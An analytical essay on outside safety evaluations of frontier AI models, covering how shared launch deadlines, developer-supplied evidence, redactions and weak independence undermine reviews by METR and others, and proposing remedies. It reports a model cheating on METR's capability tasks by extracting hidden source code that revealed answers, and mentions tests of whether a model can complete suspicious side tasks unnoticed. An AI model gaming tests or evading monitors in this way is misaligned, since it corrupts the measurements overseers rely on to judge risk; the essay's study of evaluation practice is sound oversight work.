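Over all evaluations, each reviewer misses the error 6.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.20). If their misses were independent, both would miss it 0.4% of the time (0.065^2). But if they work towards the same launch date, they are rushed at the same times, and both miss it 1.0% of the time (0.75 × 0.02^2 + 0.25 × 0.20^2).

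The second reviewer is still well worth having, since the miss rate falls from 6.5% to 1.0%. But that is about two and a half times the rate expected if the two reviewers missed errors independently, and 97% of the errors that both miss are in rushed evaluations.

| Reviewers | Chance that all of them miss the error |
|---|---|
| One, sometimes rushed | 6.5% |
| Two, rushed at the same times | 1.0% |
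| Three, rushed at the same times | 0.20% |
| Two, one of whom is never rushed | 0.13% |
| Two, neither of whom is ever rushed | 0.04% |

On these numbers, freeing one of two reviewers from the deadline does more good than hiring a third who shares it.

The table is based on the assumption that a shared deadline is the only link between the reviewers' mistakes. If 2% of errors were instead in data that only the developer could check, and its internal reviewer didn't check them, two reviewers with a shared deadline would miss about 3.0% of all errors. Unlimited time would reduce this only to 2.0%. When the developer supplies much of the evidence, an outside reviewer's access to it may matter more than the number of days available for the review.

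### How much time outsiders get

METR and OpenAI both seem to have left their elicitation of o3 incomplete, although their evaluators had different employers and used different tasks. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR describes testing o3 and the smaller o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds. It expected more elicitation to raise the scores. OpenAI reported no fine-tuning of o3 for particular fields. METR did not blame OpenAI or the launch date, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates the evaluation 16 April 2025, the same day as OpenAI's system card.

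An early finding is useful only if the developer has time to act on it. According to Sato, a METR employee, METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025. METR's full evaluation is dated 7 August, the day OpenAI launched the model. If the interim report had contained bad news, OpenAI would have had six days to investigate it or postpone the launch.

Outside evaluators have stated their time in enough detail to compare several pieces of work.

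| Work reviewed | Evaluators | Time | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days of access | Before release |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | A small METR team | 14 days to the first review, 21 to the updated one | After release |
| Anthropic's internal monitoring | One person from METR | 3 weeks | Not tied to a launch |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring | One person each from METR and Redwood Research | 3 weeks | Not tied to a launch |
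| Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Barrett and five others | About a day a week each for 3 months | After publication |
| Speed-up of AI research at Anthropic | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people | 11 weeks | Not tied to a launch |

The last of these took roughly 140 working days, and the review of Google DeepMind's case took nearly 80. Evaluators had GPT-4.5 for seven days, so only a very large team could have done that much work on it. The table is a small and uneven sample, and evaluators who had enough time may be more likely to publish their hours. Still, outside evaluators seem to get the most time when no launch depends on their findings.

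A review after release removes the deadline but comes too late to stop the release. It can also use evidence that isn't available beforehand. METR admitted that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is only modest reassurance, just as 30 years of safe flying was weak evidence about the risk of a rare fire on the Nimrod.

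METR doesn't think more testing time before each launch would be enough. It wrote in its o3 evaluation that testing capabilities before deployment "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and the Hugging Face breach began during a test, so a check at launch comes too late for some dangers.

### Evidence that comes from the developer

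When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR good access, with the final version, a version METR calls "railfree" and the model's raw written reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

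The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A fault in OpenAI's tests that lowered those scores would therefore have misled METR too. METR's discovery of the cheating was useful in its own right, but its conclusion about capability relied partly on the same tests as OpenAI's.

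METR's evaluation of GPT-5 had a similar weakness. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR had good reason to ask, because OpenAI knew things about the model's training that outsiders could not learn by testing it. But if OpenAI's staff had shared a mistaken belief about the model, they would have passed it on to METR in good faith.

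Private information can also reveal errors. Anthropic told METR that its own test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but also slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. A reviewer should reason this way if errors cluster, and METR could do so only because Anthropic had volunteered the problem.

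Even METR's longest investigation depended on Anthropic's records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews with staff and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

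Part of that estimate came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, where scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation METR considered was that Anthropic's earlier figures had been too low. If so, any estimate based on them would have had the same flaw, whoever made it.

### The August risk report

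METR's access to private documents mattered most when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible.

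METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's statement was accurate about its central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to the threshold of two, which an outsider could hardly have noticed without the private version.

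The difference affected the safety judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is the clearest case so far of an outside evaluator questioning whether a model was below a threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the July date it assessed.

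The public can check little of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since faster AI development could increase the danger METR was assessing. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was redacted.

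People outside the two organisations, though, must then take the argument largely on trust, as with the head of security in the earlier diamond example. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A third group might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents, but nobody else had access to them.

### Whether METR is independent enough

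METR has some financial independence from AI companies. It says it is funded by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. However, the companies it evaluates give it large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for model use.

Contract terms have restricted METR more than funding has. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and had a general right to veto publication. In practice, METR only had to rephrase one minor objection. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change its conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

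Even an unused veto can influence evaluators, because those who want to be invited back have a reason to avoid provoking one. METR's blunt criticism of Anthropic's reports suggests that this influence was limited. The terms improved in October 2026, when Anthropic began giving six METR employees nearly the same access as its own risk team. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic has no veto over the publication of the employees' risk analysis, but it can still require redactions of some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

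Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants, under which an auditor has a conflict if they have lived with or dated someone they are auditing.

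Social ties could weaken a review because an evaluator may go easy on a friend, or because friends may share the same beliefs about what AI models can do. METR's record is evidence against the first problem but is less informative about the second. People who read the same papers and talk over lunch may all overlook the same attack, even if they readily argue about the attacks they have thought of. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, explains that METR needs people who might otherwise work for AI developers, because the developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of training. So evaluators with the necessary expertise tend to come from the same small community.

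Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and Gyges argues that any authority METR has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR's employees can report that Anthropic has broken a promise, which may harm Anthropic, but they can't make it delay a release.

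Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, can request an external review of the risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and recommends that it do so next time.

### Rules and promises

An arrangement could remove the shared staff, the shared deadline, both or neither. Most of the recent ones deal mainly with staff.

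Companies that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could cause large-scale harm. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for a suitable evaluator and found none. Using outside evaluators makes a shared blind spot less likely, but even fully independent evaluators can start too late.

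In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days would be a large improvement on the seven that METR had with GPT-4.5, but it is a maximum, so two days would also qualify. The government's testers would still be working towards the developer's release date.

The government has also shown that an outside body can overrule a developer's launch schedule. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Such interventions would improve evaluations more if developers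 knew beforehand which test results would lead to a delay.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. It also sets out its own criteria, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as well as METR. Evaluators with different backgrounds are less likely to share a blind spot than people from one organisation.

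Anthropic's arrangement with METR may do more to relieve deadline pressure than the accord does, because continued access between launches lets evaluators start preparing as early as the developer's own staff. But METR's team works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment and with its internal tools, so a fault in a shared tool could affect both teams. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A repeatable test also lets a third party find out whether a result came from the model or from the tools.

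| Arrangement | Different staff? | Free of the launch deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with exceptions | Not by using outsiders alone |
| US framework for early access | Yes | No, but up to 30 days would help |
| White House accord | Yes | No |
| METR's continuing access to Anthropic | Yes, but with shared tools and data | Partly |
| Review after release | Yes | Yes, but too late to stop the release |

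### Comparing the remedies

Developers usually set a release date and fit the tests in before it. They could instead list the tests a model has to pass and announce a date once the evaluators have finished. Neither internal nor outside evaluators would then be working to a release deadline. In the two-reviewer example, this would cut the chance that both miss an error from 1.0% to 0.04%.

It would also delay releases the most, because every model would have to wait, including those obviously far from a threshold. A developer could reduce the delays by applying the rule only when earlier snapshots came within some set distance of the threshold. The list of tests also has to be fixed beforehand, or executives who want to launch can press for a shorter one. And waiting won't help if evaluators work as carelessly during the extra weeks as the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case did.

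An outside evaluator could have the right to delay a launch by, say, two weeks after giving a written reason. Suppose evaluators used this right in 60% of rushed evaluations and the extra time ended the rush. The share of rushed evaluations would fall from 25% to 10%, and the chance that both reviewers miss an error from 1.0% to about 0.4%.

Evaluators may hesitate to use the power to delay a release. Each delay would cost the developer money, and the developer might not invite the evaluator back, so the right would have to come from a law or a contract that the developer couldn't cancel in response. The evaluator might also become too cautious, since the public would blame it for approving a dangerous model but would rarely notice a needless delay. A fixed two-week limit would contain that problem. The FAA had much greater power over Boeing, but it had delegated so much of the work that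 it didn't know when to use that power.

An evaluator who doesn't depend on the developer's fees has less reason to give the answer the developer wants. METR's funding also pays for more staff. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But separate funding doesn't lengthen the testing window or give an evaluator access to private data. In the two-reviewer example, it would help only if it led each reviewer to miss fewer errors.

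Outside evaluators may also depend on one another. The UK AI Security Institute partners with METR and funds it. There is no sign that this has affected either one's findings, but their agreement about a model is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

A developer could state when each team received the model, how many hours people spent on each subclaim, and which version they tested. This wouldn't remove the deadline, but it would help readers judge how far to trust the result. In the example, a reader who doesn't know whether the reviewers were rushed should put the chance that both missed an error at 1.0%. Learning that they were rushed should raise that to 4%, and learning that they weren't should lower it to 0.04%.

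Publishing these figures would take almost no effort, and METR already publishes some of them. They need to be broken down by activity, because a company could otherwise report 500 hours of testing without mentioning that none were spent on fine-tuning. A breakdown would have shown that QinetiQ spent no time reading the Nimrod reports. Publication might also change behaviour before the launch, since executives may be less willing to allow only four hours for a task if they know the number will appear in the system card.

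More time does little for outside evaluators who have to rely on the developer's own scores. They also need evidence the developer didn't shape. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR recommended keeping some alignment tests away from anyone trying to improve the model's results on them. It also recommended using several different AI models, ideally with human checks, for important reviews. For capability tests, outside evaluators could likewise keep their own tasks secret and run them on a version of the model without refusals. Developers would have to allow more fine-tuning by outsiders, which raises security problems because a model trained to show its most dangerous abilities is dangerous to share.

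For a model far below every capability threshold, publishing the hours spent on evaluation and having an occasional outside review are probably enough. For a model close to a threshold, one outside team with its own evidence and the right to delay the release briefly would be more useful than several teams working to the same release deadline.
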